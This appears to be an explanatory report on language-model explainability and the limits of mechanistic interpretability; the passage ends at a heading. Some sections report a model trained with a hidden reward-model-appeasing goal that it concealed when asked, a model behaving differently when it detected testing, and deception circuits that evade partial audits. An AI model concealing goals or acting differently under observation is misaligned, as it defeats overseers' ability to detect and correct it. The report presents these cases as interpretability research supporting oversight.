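# How Much Explanation Language-Model Users Need Compared with Full Interpretability

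## What an explanation of a language model can be about, and who asks for it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text. People ask these models questions through assistants like ChatGPT and Claude, and companies build them into search engines, office software and services for lawyers and doctors. Developers, the organisations that train the models, cannot fully explain how a model arrives at a given answer, but the users who asked the question still have to decide what to do with the answer. Calls for "explainable" or "interpretable" AI respond to this problem. But researchers, lawmakers and users mean quite different things by an explanation, and only some of these kinds of explanation are available today.

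Suppose a person on a blood thinner has a headache and asks a general assistant whether ibuprofen is safe. A sound answer is no, not without asking a doctor or pharmacist first. Blood thinners slow clotting, and ibuprofen also interferes with clotting and can irritate the stomach lining, so the combination makes a serious bleed more likely. If the assistant answers along these lines, the person may want to know why. Knowing roughly what happened between the question and the answer helps show what a reply could contain.

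### How a language model produces an answer

The software splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text. If the question is q and the answer consists of the tokens t₁, t₂ and so on, the probability of the answer is P(t₁ | q) × P(t₂ | q, t₁) × P(t₃ | q, t₁, t₂), continued to the last token. Liao and Vaughan (2023) point out in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* that the same prompt can produce different responses, depending on how the software picks from these probabilities. Producing one token at a time does not rule out planning. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that a model writing a rhyming couplet often represented candidate rhyme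 words internally before it began the second line.

A language model computes with two kinds of numbers, parameters and activations. The parameters, or weights, are the strengths of the connections between simple processing units called neurons, which sit in layers. They stay fixed once training ends and are the same for every user. The activations are the values the neurons take while the model processes a particular text. Between the layers of neurons, a step called attention moves information from one token to another. The model scores how well each token matches the others, turns the scores into proportions, and blends the tokens' contents in those proportions (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025, *Explainability of Large Language Models*). This lets the model use the words "blood thinner" from elsewhere in the question when it processes "ibuprofen".

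According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers pre-train a model by exposing it to billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Post-training then refines the model, partly by rewarding outputs that people prefer. Finally, the developer combines the model with other components into a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines the GPT-5 model with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Explaining an answer can therefore involve more than the model. If the assistant retrieved a page on drug interactions before it answered, that search is part of the explanation, and the user can read the page.

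### Why the developers cannot read the reasons off the parameters

In a conventional program for checking prescriptions, a programmer writes a rule that returns a warning when ibuprofen is prescribed with a blood thinner. Pointing to that rule explains the warning. Nobody wrote such a rule into a language model. As OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes, developers design the rules of training, and the model's behaviour emerges from that training.

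A developer can print out every weight, but the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more, and most neurons take part in many seemingly unrelated tasks. Lindsey and colleagues mention a likely cause called superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept cannot have a neuron of its own. The model's representation of the fact about bleeding is probably spread over many weights that also serve other purposes. The training data do not settle the question either. Liao and Vaughan note that the data come from vast and diverse sources, often without thorough documentation, which makes it hard or impossible to establish what a model was trained on.

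Secrecy is a separate obstacle because many companies don't release their weights or training details, so outsiders can only send prompts and study the outputs. A law could require disclosure, but it would not make the weights legible. Ehsan and Riedl (2024) argue in *Explainable AI Reloaded* that even with full access, the raw values would be meaningless to most people. They ask how knowing what activates "neuron #2142" would help a high-school student use ChatGPT for homework.

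Researchers can recover parts of the process through mechanistic interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour by its internal representations and computations. They identify patterns that correspond to concepts ("features") and the paths between them ("circuits"). The work is slow, taking a few hours of human effort for prompts of only tens of words, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

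### Mechanism, reasons and information for use

The mechanism is what the model computed. An account of it refers to weights, activations or training data, and is true or false depending on what happened inside the model. Lindsey and colleagues at the developer Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model, the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a mild headache, nausea and high blood pressure. Asked to complete a sentence naming one other symptom to ask about, the model answered "visual disturbances". The researchers found features inside the model for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although the word did not appear in the prompt. The features for pregnancy contributed most to activating these, followed by those for blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the most likely answer changed to decreased appetite,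 a symptom of the alternative diagnosis, a disorder of the bile system. This is good evidence that the preeclampsia features helped to cause the original answer. The account is still partial, and the researchers warn that it does not justify trusting a model's medical answers without human experts.

Reasons are the considerations that favour an answer. Philosophers distinguish normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reasons for Action*, 2016). Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar distinction for machines. A justification explains why a decision is good, but it need not describe how the decision came about. The risk of bleeding is a normative reason against taking ibuprofen, regardless of who states it or what happened inside the model.

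A user who asks a model "why?" usually gets a self-explanation, which is the model's own account of why it gave an answer. This account can give good reasons for the answer while misdescribing the mechanism that produced it. For example, Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude adds 36 and 59, and found that one path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, Claude described the school method of carrying the one. That method does prove that the sum is 95, but it differs from the computation the researchers found.

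*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) explains why the two can differ. When a user asks for an explanation, the model generates it token by token, as it did the original answer, with no record of its earlier weights and activations to draw on. Sarkar calls the result an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it appears to describe. Researchers have to test whether such explanations nevertheless sometimes match the computation behind the original answer.

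Information for use helps a person decide what to do with an output. It includes how often the model is right on such questions, where it tends to fail, which sources support the answer, how to check it and where to appeal. Sarkar argues that explanations must mainly provide this kind of decision support. When an assistant has written a spreadsheet formula, he says, the user gains far more from learning what the formula does than how the model produced it. Ehsan and Riedl similarly judge an explanation by what its recipient can do with it. They had asked ChatGPT to summarise a paper they had written. It invented the authors' names, which they saw at once, and added a third dimension to a framework that had two, which one of them almost missed. A warning about which details to verify would have helped them more than information about any of the model's neurons.

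An older hospital example shows how much the three can differ. In Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021), the medical informatics professor Nigam Shah recalls a model that predicted deaths in hospital partly from whether a priest had visited the patient. The visit is part of the mechanism but not a medical reason to expect a death, and clinicians who saw it might distrust the prediction. Yet if nine of the last ten such predictions had proved correct, the staff would know enough to call the family. Shah's classification differs slightly from the one used here. His "engineers'" explanation is the mechanism and his "trust-inducing" explanation is close to information for use, but his "causal" explanation, of why an input led to an output, can involve both mechanism and reasons.

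For the person with the headache, the three would look something like this:

- An account of the mechanism, if someone traced it, might run: features for blood thinners and for ibuprofen together activated features for bleeding, and these raised the probability of "No" as the first token. This is an invented trace, modelled on the preeclampsia case.
- The reasons are that both drugs interfere with clotting and that ibuprofen can irritate the stomach, so a bleed becomes more likely and harder to stop.
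- Information for use would include the assistant's error rate on questions about drug interactions, a link to the medicine's official leaflet, a reminder that the assistant does not know the person's dose or medical history, and the advice to ask a pharmacist before taking anything.

The differences matter more if the assistant wrongly says that ibuprofen is fine. A trace might show that the words "blood thinner" had hardly any effect on the output, which would greatly interest the developer. A statement of reasons might include the facts that ibuprofen is sold without prescription and works well for headaches, but neither would alert the person to the danger. An error rate is also of limited help, because a model that is right 95 times in 100 may be wrong this time. Of the items on the list, the leaflet and the pharmacist are the most likely to reveal the mistake, and using them doesn't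 require knowing how the model works.

### One output or the whole model

Each of these explanations can concern a single output or the model in general. Atakishiyev and colleagues separate local explainability, which explains a model's predictions on particular tasks, from mechanistic interpretability, which studies its inner workings. But mechanistic work can also be local, as with the diagram Lindsey and colleagues drew for the preeclampsia answer, which holds for that prompt. Their method also yields "global weights", which estimate how all the features they identified interact regardless of the prompt. They used these weights to look for features that lead the model to refuse harmful requests in general.

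Reasons and information can also apply to one answer or to many. The bleeding risk supports one answer, while a published policy that the assistant should refer people on prescription medicines to a professional would give a reason for thousands. A citation supports a single answer, and an error rate describes performance over many questions. Evidence that one output is sound therefore doesn't show that the model as a whole is. Someone who has correctly traced the ibuprofen answer has learned little about how the model would answer a question about aspirin, or the same question in another language.

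From here on, full interpretability means a complete and faithful account of how a model computes all its outputs, in terms a person can follow. An explanation is faithful if it identifies what actually produced the output. Full interpretability is the most demanding kind of explanation, and a person may have good reasons to want another kind.

### Who asks for an explanation, and for what

*Making Sense of the Unsensible* (Herrera, 2025) adopts a list of six audiences for explanations: developers, designers, owners, users, regulators and society. Liao and Vaughan add people affected by a model's output, who may never have used it, and companies that build applications on a model they did not train. Five groups are enough for this report. In what follows, a "deployer" is the organisation that offers a model to users or applies it to people.

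| Who asks | What they have to decide or do | What they mostly need |
|---|---|---|
| User | Whether to act on an answer | Information for use, and reasons they can check |
| Affected person | Whether to accept or contest a decision | The factors that counted, and a route of appeal |
| Deployer | Whether, where and how to use the model | Error rates on its own tasks, known failures, notice of changes |
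| Auditor or regulator | Whether the model and its use meet a standard | Records and test results, sometimes the mechanism |
| Developer | How to repair faults, and whether to release | The mechanism, and test results |

The roles overlap. Liao and Vaughan describe a writer who experiments with a model for help with drafting, and who is therefore somewhere between a user and an application developer. They would also count readers of the finished article as users of the output, and people mentioned in the article as affected parties.

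Developers and auditors have the clearest use for explanations of a model's mechanism. Anthropic's researchers studied a version of Claude trained to pursue a hidden goal of appeasing the biases of the automated scoring models used in training. The model tended not to reveal this goal when asked directly, but the researchers found features connected with it using interpretability methods. An auditor who relied on the model's own statements might have passed it. Deployers often have less access. A pharmacy chain that uses a model over the internet may not see the weights or the details of an update. Realistically, it can test the model on questions like its customers' and ask the developer about changes.

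People affected by a decision need to know what they can dispute or improve, a need that users often lack. Herrera gives the example of a rejected loan applicant. The applicant learns that a credit score of 580 and an income of $25,000 weighed most against approval, and that an income of around $43,000 would probably have changed the outcome. The model in this example has a short list of numerical inputs. Measuring what each part of the input contributed is much harder for a language model that reads a free-text application.

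The applicant also needs to know the factors that actually produced the refusal. If the real cause was a postcode, a plausible explanation about income would hide the applicant's grounds for complaint. Shah thinks that well-tested medical models can often do without explanations, but wants the law to require a causal explanation where automated systems deny people jobs, bail, loans or housing. The person with the headache can judge the warning about bleeding on its merits, whether or not it had anything to do with the model's computation. But if a pharmacy used the same model to screen repeat prescriptions and it blocked theirs, they would be an affected person. They would want to know what in their record had led to the refusal, so that they could correct any error.

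## Whether a language model can be fully interpreted

Full interpretability requires an account of the model that is complete, faithful and possible for a person to follow. An account can have some of these properties without the others, so researchers need a separate test for each. A printout of the weights, together with the program that runs them, is complete and faithful, but nobody can follow it. A rule such as "the assistant sends questions about prescription medicines to a pharmacist" is easy to follow and might predict most of the answers, but it doesn't describe the computation that produces them.

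Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, propose several such tests. To measure completeness, researchers can swap part of a model's activations for the values that an account reconstructs, and see how well the model still predicts text. They score the predictions by their loss, a measure of error on which lower is better. The share of the part's work that the account recovers is

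(loss with the part disabled − loss with the reconstruction) ÷ (loss with the part disabled − original loss)

Suppose a language model's loss is 2.0, disabling one part of the model raises it to 5.0, and replacing that part with a reconstruction lowers it to 2.6. The reconstruction then reverses 2.4 of the 3.0 increase, or 80%.

Tests of faithfulness involve changing the model. If an explanation attributes a behaviour to certain components, disabling them should remove the behaviour (they are necessary), and disabling everything else should preserve it (they are sufficient). To measure how much an explanation helps people, Barez and colleagues suggest asking them to predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, with and without the explanation. If people correctly predict 60% of the answers without it and 75% with it, the explanation has improved their accuracy by 15 percentage points.

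Whether a person can follow an account also depends on the terms it uses. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) uses David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Engineers choose the training objective and understand the chips and matrix multiplications very well, but they don't understand the procedure. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) sets out three conditions for a model that a person with limited time could understand. Each concept must mean the same thing in the model as it does to the person, and the output must depend only on those concepts. The combinations of concepts must also be short enough to reason about, since a rule with a thousand conditions could be well defined and still be useless to a human reader.

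### Extracting features

Most neurons serve many purposes, so researchers look for patterns across many neurons instead. Suppose a model with only two neurons represents "bleeding" as the pattern (1, 0), "dosage" as (−0.5, 0.87) and "pharmacy" as (−0.5, −0.87). If the neurons take the values (−1, 1.74), both are active and neither alone reveals much, but together their values are exactly twice the pattern for "dosage".

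The same values also equal three times "dosage" plus one "bleeding" plus one "pharmacy", because the three patterns cancel out when added together. Researchers therefore need a rule for choosing between such descriptions, and they usually favour the one with fewer active concepts.

A sparse autoencoder applies this rule. It is a small neural network that researchers train on the activations of the model they are studying. One half, the encoder, turns the list of activations h into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero. The other half, the decoder, rebuilds the activations from z. Each entry of z is a candidate feature. In the basic version, training minimises

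‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here ĥ is the rebuilt list, ‖h − ĥ‖² is the squared error of the reconstruction, and ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the entries in z. In the two-neuron case, that sum is 2 for "dosage" alone and 5 for the longer description, so the penalty is lower for "dosage" alone. Researchers choose the length of z and the value of λ, which sets how much accuracy they will give up for a shorter description. Other versions keep only the largest entries, commonly 32 to 150 of them, and set the rest to zero.

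Training produces features without names. To name a feature, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active and look for what they have in common. Because there can be millions of features, researchers leave most of this work to language models. One model writes a description, such as "Python code related to file input and output". Another uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in new text, and researchers score the description by how well the predictions match the feature's real activity. Barez and colleagues warn that a systematic error in the describing model can spread to every feature it labels.

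The features also have faults. A feature for words starting with S may stay inactive on "short" because a more specific feature for that word has absorbed part of its role. Anyone using the general feature as a detector would miss the word. In poorly tuned autoencoders, 10 to 50% of the features almost never activate.

### Joining features into circuits

A list of active features shows what the model represents at one point in its computation, but not how one feature causes another. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) connected features using a cross-layer transcoder. An autoencoder reconstructs the activations it receives, while a transcoder uses the input to the model's neurons to reproduce their output, so it can stand in for them. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can also contribute to all later layers, which makes the resulting circuits simpler.

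The researchers put the transcoder in place of the neurons and called the result a "replacement model". They then ran a prompt through it while holding fixed the attention patterns of the original model. Under these conditions, the direct influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

influence of feature s on feature t = activation of s × weight of the connection from s to t

A feature activates if the influences arriving at it add up to more than its threshold. Ameisen and colleagues draw these influences as an "attribution graph", a diagram of how the features active on one prompt led to the output.

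These diagrams can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, with about a hundred features active at each token. The researchers keep the parts that matter most to the output, which typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth. The remaining diagram often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. The researchers then group similar features by hand and simplify again.

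Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with a transcoder of 30 million features. They gave the model an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also showed direct connections from Dallas to Austin. The model seems to have used two-step reasoning and a shortcut at the same time, so an account of only the two steps would have been incomplete.

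### Testing a circuit by intervention

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Lindsey and colleagues tested this one by changing activations inside Claude. When they suppressed the features for Dallas, those for Texas weakened, those for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something else. When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated features for California, which they had found using a similar prompt about Oakland, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

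This swap is strong evidence, because a merely plausible account of the model would not have predicted that answer. Other agreements between graph and experiment are weaker evidence. The technique holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects before that layer match the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely mainly on changes in the model's output.

A more demanding method, causal scrubbing, tests whether the details an explanation treats as irrelevant really are. Researchers replace activations with ones from other inputs, choosing replacements that should make no difference if the explanation is right, and check whether the behaviour persists. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and it typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in a behaviour. One reason is that models often have several routes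 to the same output, so disabling one may change little even though the model was using it.

### How much of a model these methods explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged for themselves what was satisfying, and even the successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the model they understood. For example, they found features for planned rhymes in about half the poems they studied, but could not tell whether the model hadn't planned the others or the transcoder had missed the planning.

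A second measure is how often the replacement model's most likely next token matches the original model's. Ameisen and colleagues found a match in 50% of cases with their largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model. They excluded tokens that the original model got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence, so easy cases did not inflate the result. They can make the match exact for a single prompt, but only by adding correction terms for whatever the features miss, and nobody can interpret those terms. Because attention is held fixed, the graphs also show what information moved between tokens but not why it moved, which is the main thing to explain for some prompts.

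Some researchers try to train models that are easier to interpret. In a weight-sparse model, training forces most of the weights to zero, so each neuron has few connections. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) compares circuits in these models with a well-known circuit that researchers found in an ordinary model in 2022. That circuit, which identifies which of two people in a sentence receives something, contained over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels, and did not cover the neurons. In the sparse models, half a dozen channels and neurons were enough to explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity, and a researcher could often understand the circuit fully in a day.

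Gao acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because his team at OpenAI built new models instead of explaining an existing one. Neurons picked at random from the sparse models are also much less clear than those in the chosen circuits. Barez and colleagues report that greater sparsity makes a model less capable, although larger sparse models lose less. Keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters remains difficult, and the largest ordinary models are thousands of times bigger. Training sparse models also takes far more computing power than training ordinary ones.

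Other results from 2026 are more encouraging about whether models can become more interpretable without losing capability. Barez and colleagues describe work by Draye and colleagues, who retrained an existing language model so that each attention head looked at only a few tokens. Its performance stayed close to the original, and its attribution graphs became easier to analyse. Barbiero and colleagues go further, arguing that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability results from how models are designed. The language models they built to satisfy their conditions performed as well as equivalent opaque ones. If this holds for larger models, developers will have less reason to accept opacity for the sake of performance. But the conditions concern what the concepts mean and how the output depends on them. A model could meet them even if it remained unclear how it computes each concept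 from the text, so it would not necessarily be fully interpretable in the sense used here.

Prediction has progressed less. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which AI agents had to predict how a model would behave under different circumstances. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents with only transcripts of its behaviour. The tools may improve, but seeing more of a model's internals has not yet reliably made it more predictable. Keller and Eisenmann conclude that explanation methods are still far from explaining everything language models do.

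### What the unexplained part can hide

Partial coverage is a larger problem because researchers can't be sure that the unexplained part of a model resembles the rest. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports finding no circuit for deception. Such a circuit could be in the other 70%, and could even involve features that the team had seen and dismissed because their descriptions sounded harmless.

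Failing to find a dangerous mechanism in a model may be only weak evidence that none exists. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a model contains such a mechanism, and that the available methods would find it a quarter of the time and never give a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance that the mechanism is there falls only to 0.075 ÷ 0.975, or about 7.7%. Methods that found 95% of such mechanisms would lower it to about 0.6%. Lindsey and colleagues consider it very likely that their own method would miss important safety-relevant computation, and conclude that finding no problem should change anyone's confidence only modestly.

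This limits claims that something is absent from a model more than claims that something is present. The Texas features in Claude are real whatever else the model contains. But full interpretability requires claims of absence, because an account of all outputs has to show that no other mechanism would change them.

### Several accounts of the same network

Even a carefully tested account may turn out to be incomplete, as happened with some networks that researchers trained to combine the elements of a mathematical group. Adding hours on a clock is a simple example of a group operation. One way to add 7 and 8 hours is to treat them as angles. The sum of 210 and 240 degrees is 450 degrees, which is the same position on a clock as 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. Another way is to use remainders. Dividing 7 and 8 by 3 leaves 1 and 2, which add up to 3, and dividing that by 3 leaves 0. Dividing 7 and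 8 by 4 leaves 3 and 0, which add up to 3. The only hour that leaves 0 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4 is 3 o'clock. Someone who saw only the answers could not tell which method produced them.

Barez and colleagues recount how the explanations of these networks developed. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues proposed an account based on representation theory, which describes group elements as matrices, much as the angles describe hours as rotations. In 2024 Stander and colleagues argued that this was incomplete and offered an account based on cosets, the blocks into which a group divides, much as the remainders sort the hours. In 2025 Wu and colleagues showed that both accounts were incomplete and presented a broader one that included them. This can be read as ordinary scientific progress, since the last account kept what was useful in the earlier ones. It is less reassuring for anyone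 who wants a guarantee that an explanation is complete, because two serious attempts at reverse engineering fell short even though the networks had a single, precisely defined task.

Mathematicians call a structure identifiable if the data determine it uniquely. For features, this would mean that training an autoencoder recovers the model's true features, if it has any, apart from their order and scale. Barez and colleagues explain that this works when the patterns for different features hardly overlap. In large language models, they overlap considerably. If researchers train the same autoencoder twice on the same data with different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features match. Frequent and clear features tend to reappear, but rare ones vary, which is a problem for safety work because the rare features may matter most there. One remedy, which Miller and colleagues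 used in 2026, is to retrain the language model together with the autoencoder so that the patterns overlap less. This makes the features more reliable, but it also changes the model that researchers set out to explain.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) list a 2025 paper on identifiability by Méloux and colleagues among the significant critiques of the field. Williams and colleagues think researchers should not expect one true way of dividing a network into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and none is the only correct level. A larger autoencoder might likewise split a feature for "bank" into one for investment banks and one for river banks. Either set of features could be useful, depending on whether the aim is to control the model, predict it or detect deception.

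Two accounts of a network can use different parts and both be correct if they describe it at different levels of detail, just as two maps of a city at different scales can both be accurate. But accounts can also differ because one has missed something. Researchers often can't tell whether two accounts differ only in their level of detail or one is incomplete, unless they find an input on which the accounts predict different outputs.

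### The cost of finding circuits

Any group of components might be the circuit behind a behaviour. A model with only 100 components has 2¹⁰⁰ possible groups, or about 10³⁰, and checking them all at a billion tests a second would take about 40 trillion years. Williams and colleagues also count a 2024 paper by Adolfi and colleagues, on the computational complexity of finding circuits, among the important critiques.

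Practical methods for finding circuits avoid the exhaustive search. Automatic circuit discovery works backwards from the output and removes each connection that makes little difference. It needs a separate run of the model for every connection, and the result depends on the order of removal and on the threshold for "little". Edge attribution patching is faster because it estimates the importance of all connections from two forward runs and one backward run. It assumes that effects grow in proportion to the size of a change, so it can misjudge connections that matter only in combination. Both methods are useful, but neither can rule out that a smaller or quite different circuit would explain the behaviour equally well.

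Transcoders have a cost of their own. According to Barez and colleagues, training one for Gemma-2-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, took about 3,844 hours of computing on H100 chips. A large company can easily afford that, and the same transcoder then serves for many prompts. But the size of a full cross-layer transcoder grows with the square of the number of layers. If a model has L layers and d activations per token in each, and the transcoder has e × d features per layer, then it has

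e × d² × (L² + 3L) ÷ 2

parameters. The open model Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, 4,096 activations per token and 8 billion parameters. With e set to 32, its transcoder would have about 300 billion parameters, nearly forty times as many as the model itself.

Changes in model design also make interpretation harder. Many recent models contain small sub-networks called experts, from 8 to 256 or more in a layer, and use only some of them for each token. If researchers change an activation, later layers may select different experts, which makes it hard to tell whether the original activation or the change of experts affected the output.

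### Whether to aim for full understanding

Gao thinks researchers should still aim for full interpretability, for two main reasons. He compares studying a model's outward behaviour to debugging a program with print statements, each of which gives a little information and may mislead. Understanding the mechanism is like using a debugger, which can reveal many false assumptions at once. He also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones, and someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to foresee when it will stop working.

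Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures of understanding that he and his colleagues can think of, so they use weaker measures and plan to tighten them. He hopes to produce an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, and to apply the lessons to GPT-2. He concedes that fully understanding neural networks may be impossible, but argues that the attempt is worthwhile because success would be very valuable.

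Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that nobody can stop the progress of AI but that people can influence the order in which things are built. *Tracing Thought in Language Models*, an essay about Anthropic's research, quotes his description of the present lack of understanding as "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". His argument supports working on interpretability before models become much more powerful, but it doesn't show whether that work can ever be finished.

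Nanda and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Barez and colleagues, argue for a pragmatic programme in which researchers work on concrete tasks that can be measured on today's models. They think this can do a great deal of good without full understanding. For example, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when there were signs that it was being tested. Researchers identified a pattern of activations connected with this and suppressed it to see how the model behaved without it, and they did not need to know the whole mechanism to do so. In another exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to discover it, which let them compare the teams' methods on a problem with a known answer.

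A commenter on Gao's essay doubts that the ambitious goal is coherent. If full understanding means that one person can answer any question about a model, it is out of reach, because a model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Looking up only the details relevant to each question would not make the person certain of an answer, because they would still need all the details to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it. The remaining option is to accept strong but inconclusive evidence, which the commenter sees as little different from the pragmatic programme.

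The argument is persuasive that no single person could fully interpret a language model, but it is weaker against knowledge spread across many people and programs, which is how engineers understand an airliner. Another commenter makes a better case for seeking deeper understanding. If developers use a partial signal of bad behaviour to improve their models, they create pressure towards models that hide the signal. A deeper understanding may be harder to evade, and AI systems may be able to do much of the work needed to obtain it, provided people can check that work.

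Williams and colleagues cite Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), who criticise mechanistic interpretability as reductionist, meaning that it tries to explain a complex system through its smallest parts. Williams and colleagues reply that an explanation can be mechanistic at any level, and that higher-level mechanisms are no less real than lower ones. This reply succeeds as a defence of the field, but it also makes full interpretability a less natural goal, because researchers who choose a level to suit their purpose have no particular reason to describe everything.

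Neither the ambitious nor the pragmatic interpretability programme has produced a full account of a deployed language model. The evidence for the ambitious programme comes mostly from small or specially built models, and the pragmatic programme does not attempt a full account. No one has shown that full interpretability is impossible, but no current method would achieve it for the models people use.

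### How long a complete account would be

Suppose researchers overcame all these difficulties and could explain a trillion-parameter model with one 20-word sentence for every million parameters, which is a very generous assumption about compression. The full account would have a million sentences, or 20 million words. At 250 words a minute, reading it would take over 1,300 hours, or about eight months of full-time work, and the developer might well have replaced the model by then.

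Researchers have extracted 30 million features from Claude 3.5 Haiku with a transcoder. A 20-word description of each would total 600 million words, which would take 40,000 hours to read, or about twenty working years. The descriptions would still leave out the connections between the features, and Lindsey and colleagues found that describing the mechanisms faithfully apparently requires an overwhelmingly large causal graph.

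Specialists could search a complete account of a model for the part that concerns a particular fault, but a user who wanted an explanation would need a summary. For the person who asked about ibuprofen, the summary might be a paragraph that traced the warning to features for blood thinners and bleeding. Someone would have to decide which of the other active features to leave out, and the person would have to rely on that decision with no practical way to check it. The same would be true if the summary came from a model trained to report on itself.

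## Whether users need full interpretability

No user could read a complete account of a language model, but that doesn't settle whether users need one, since people can need things that nobody can give them. The argument that they do not need it starts from what explanations are for:

1. Users need explanations in order to decide whether to rely on an output, correct errors, contest decisions and learn.
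2. Something less than a full account of the mechanism is enough for each of these purposes.
3. Users need full interpretability only if one of their purposes requires it.
4. Therefore, users do not need full interpretability.

An opponent could look for a purpose missing from the list, or for one on the list that smaller explanations fail to serve.

Some of the most useful information for deciding whether to rely on a model comes from outside the model. Ehsan and Riedl describe a salesman who trusts an AI pricing tool because it shows the factors behind its recommended price, and then loses the client. In a second version, he also sees that more than 65% of his colleagues rejected the tool's recommendation, and that a director sold the product at a loss because of budget cuts during the pandemic. A full account of the tool's computation would not have included either fact.

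Correcting errors is harder. González Barman, Wood and Pawlowski (2024), in *Beyond transparency and explainability*, consider explanations that identify which words in a prompt most influenced the output. A user can learn little from this about whether the output is right or how to change the prompt to get a better one. A fuller account of the mechanism might help a developer repair the model, but users can't edit its weights. They can rephrase the question, supply missing facts or go to another source.

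A person who wants to contest a decision needs a faithful explanation of that decision, but not of everything else the model does. A refused loan applicant, for example, does not need to know how the same model translates poetry. The bank can find part of the explanation by changing details of the application and running the model again. If changing only the postcode turns the refusal into an approval, the postcode mattered. If the refusal stands, the result is less conclusive, because the model may have inferred the neighbourhood from something else, such as the name of a school.

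The second premise is weakest when the user's purpose is learning. Someone learning about blood thinners needs reasons and sources, but someone learning how language models work wants to understand the mechanism itself. Even so, they can learn a good deal from one well-traced circuit, just as students can learn how the heart pumps blood without a complete account of the body.

### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

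In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors have long used treatments without knowing how they work. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) quotes his examples but disputes his conclusion. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Nigam Shah, in the Stanford HAI article, says the same of most of the 4,900 routinely prescribed drugs. Doctors use them because randomised trials showed a benefit.

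Plausible theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing more tissue would keep breast cancer from returning. Trials later showed that they were wrong. London concludes that careful testing should come before explanation where knowledge of causes is patchy. He calls a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models a "lethal prejudice". If an opaque system finds 95 of 100 cancers and an interpretable one finds 90, choosing the interpretable one means missing five more.

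Hatherley and colleagues reply that patients benefit only if doctors act on a system's output, and that experts are more inclined to reject a system they find opaque. Suppose that doctors act on 95% of the interpretable system's correct warnings but only 75% of the opaque system's. The interpretable system then leads to treatment for about 86 of the 100 patients, and the opaque one for about 71. These numbers are invented, but they show how the less accurate system could do more good. London's proposals partly allow for this, since he wants trials that compare a system with existing care and measure what happens to patients, and those results would reflect how doctors react to the system.

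The interpretability that Hatherley and colleagues defend is also far from full interpretability. They want doctors to be able to make sense of a system's outputs, and they point out that most doctors would learn almost nothing from an explanation written for manufacturers and auditors.

A harder case for London is a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, so they survived more often. A hospital that used the score to decide whom to send home would have endangered these patients. London answers that the prediction was correct for patients who receive the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it to answer a different question. That seems right, but somebody still has to find out what a model's score can be used to decide, and the patient can't do that.

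London would therefore restrict each system to the tasks on which it has passed tests, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. But a general assistant answers questions about almost anything. The comparison with aspirin is a good argument for using a well-tested tool that checks drug interactions, and a much weaker one for using an assistant that also answers questions about drugs.

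### Driving without being a mechanic

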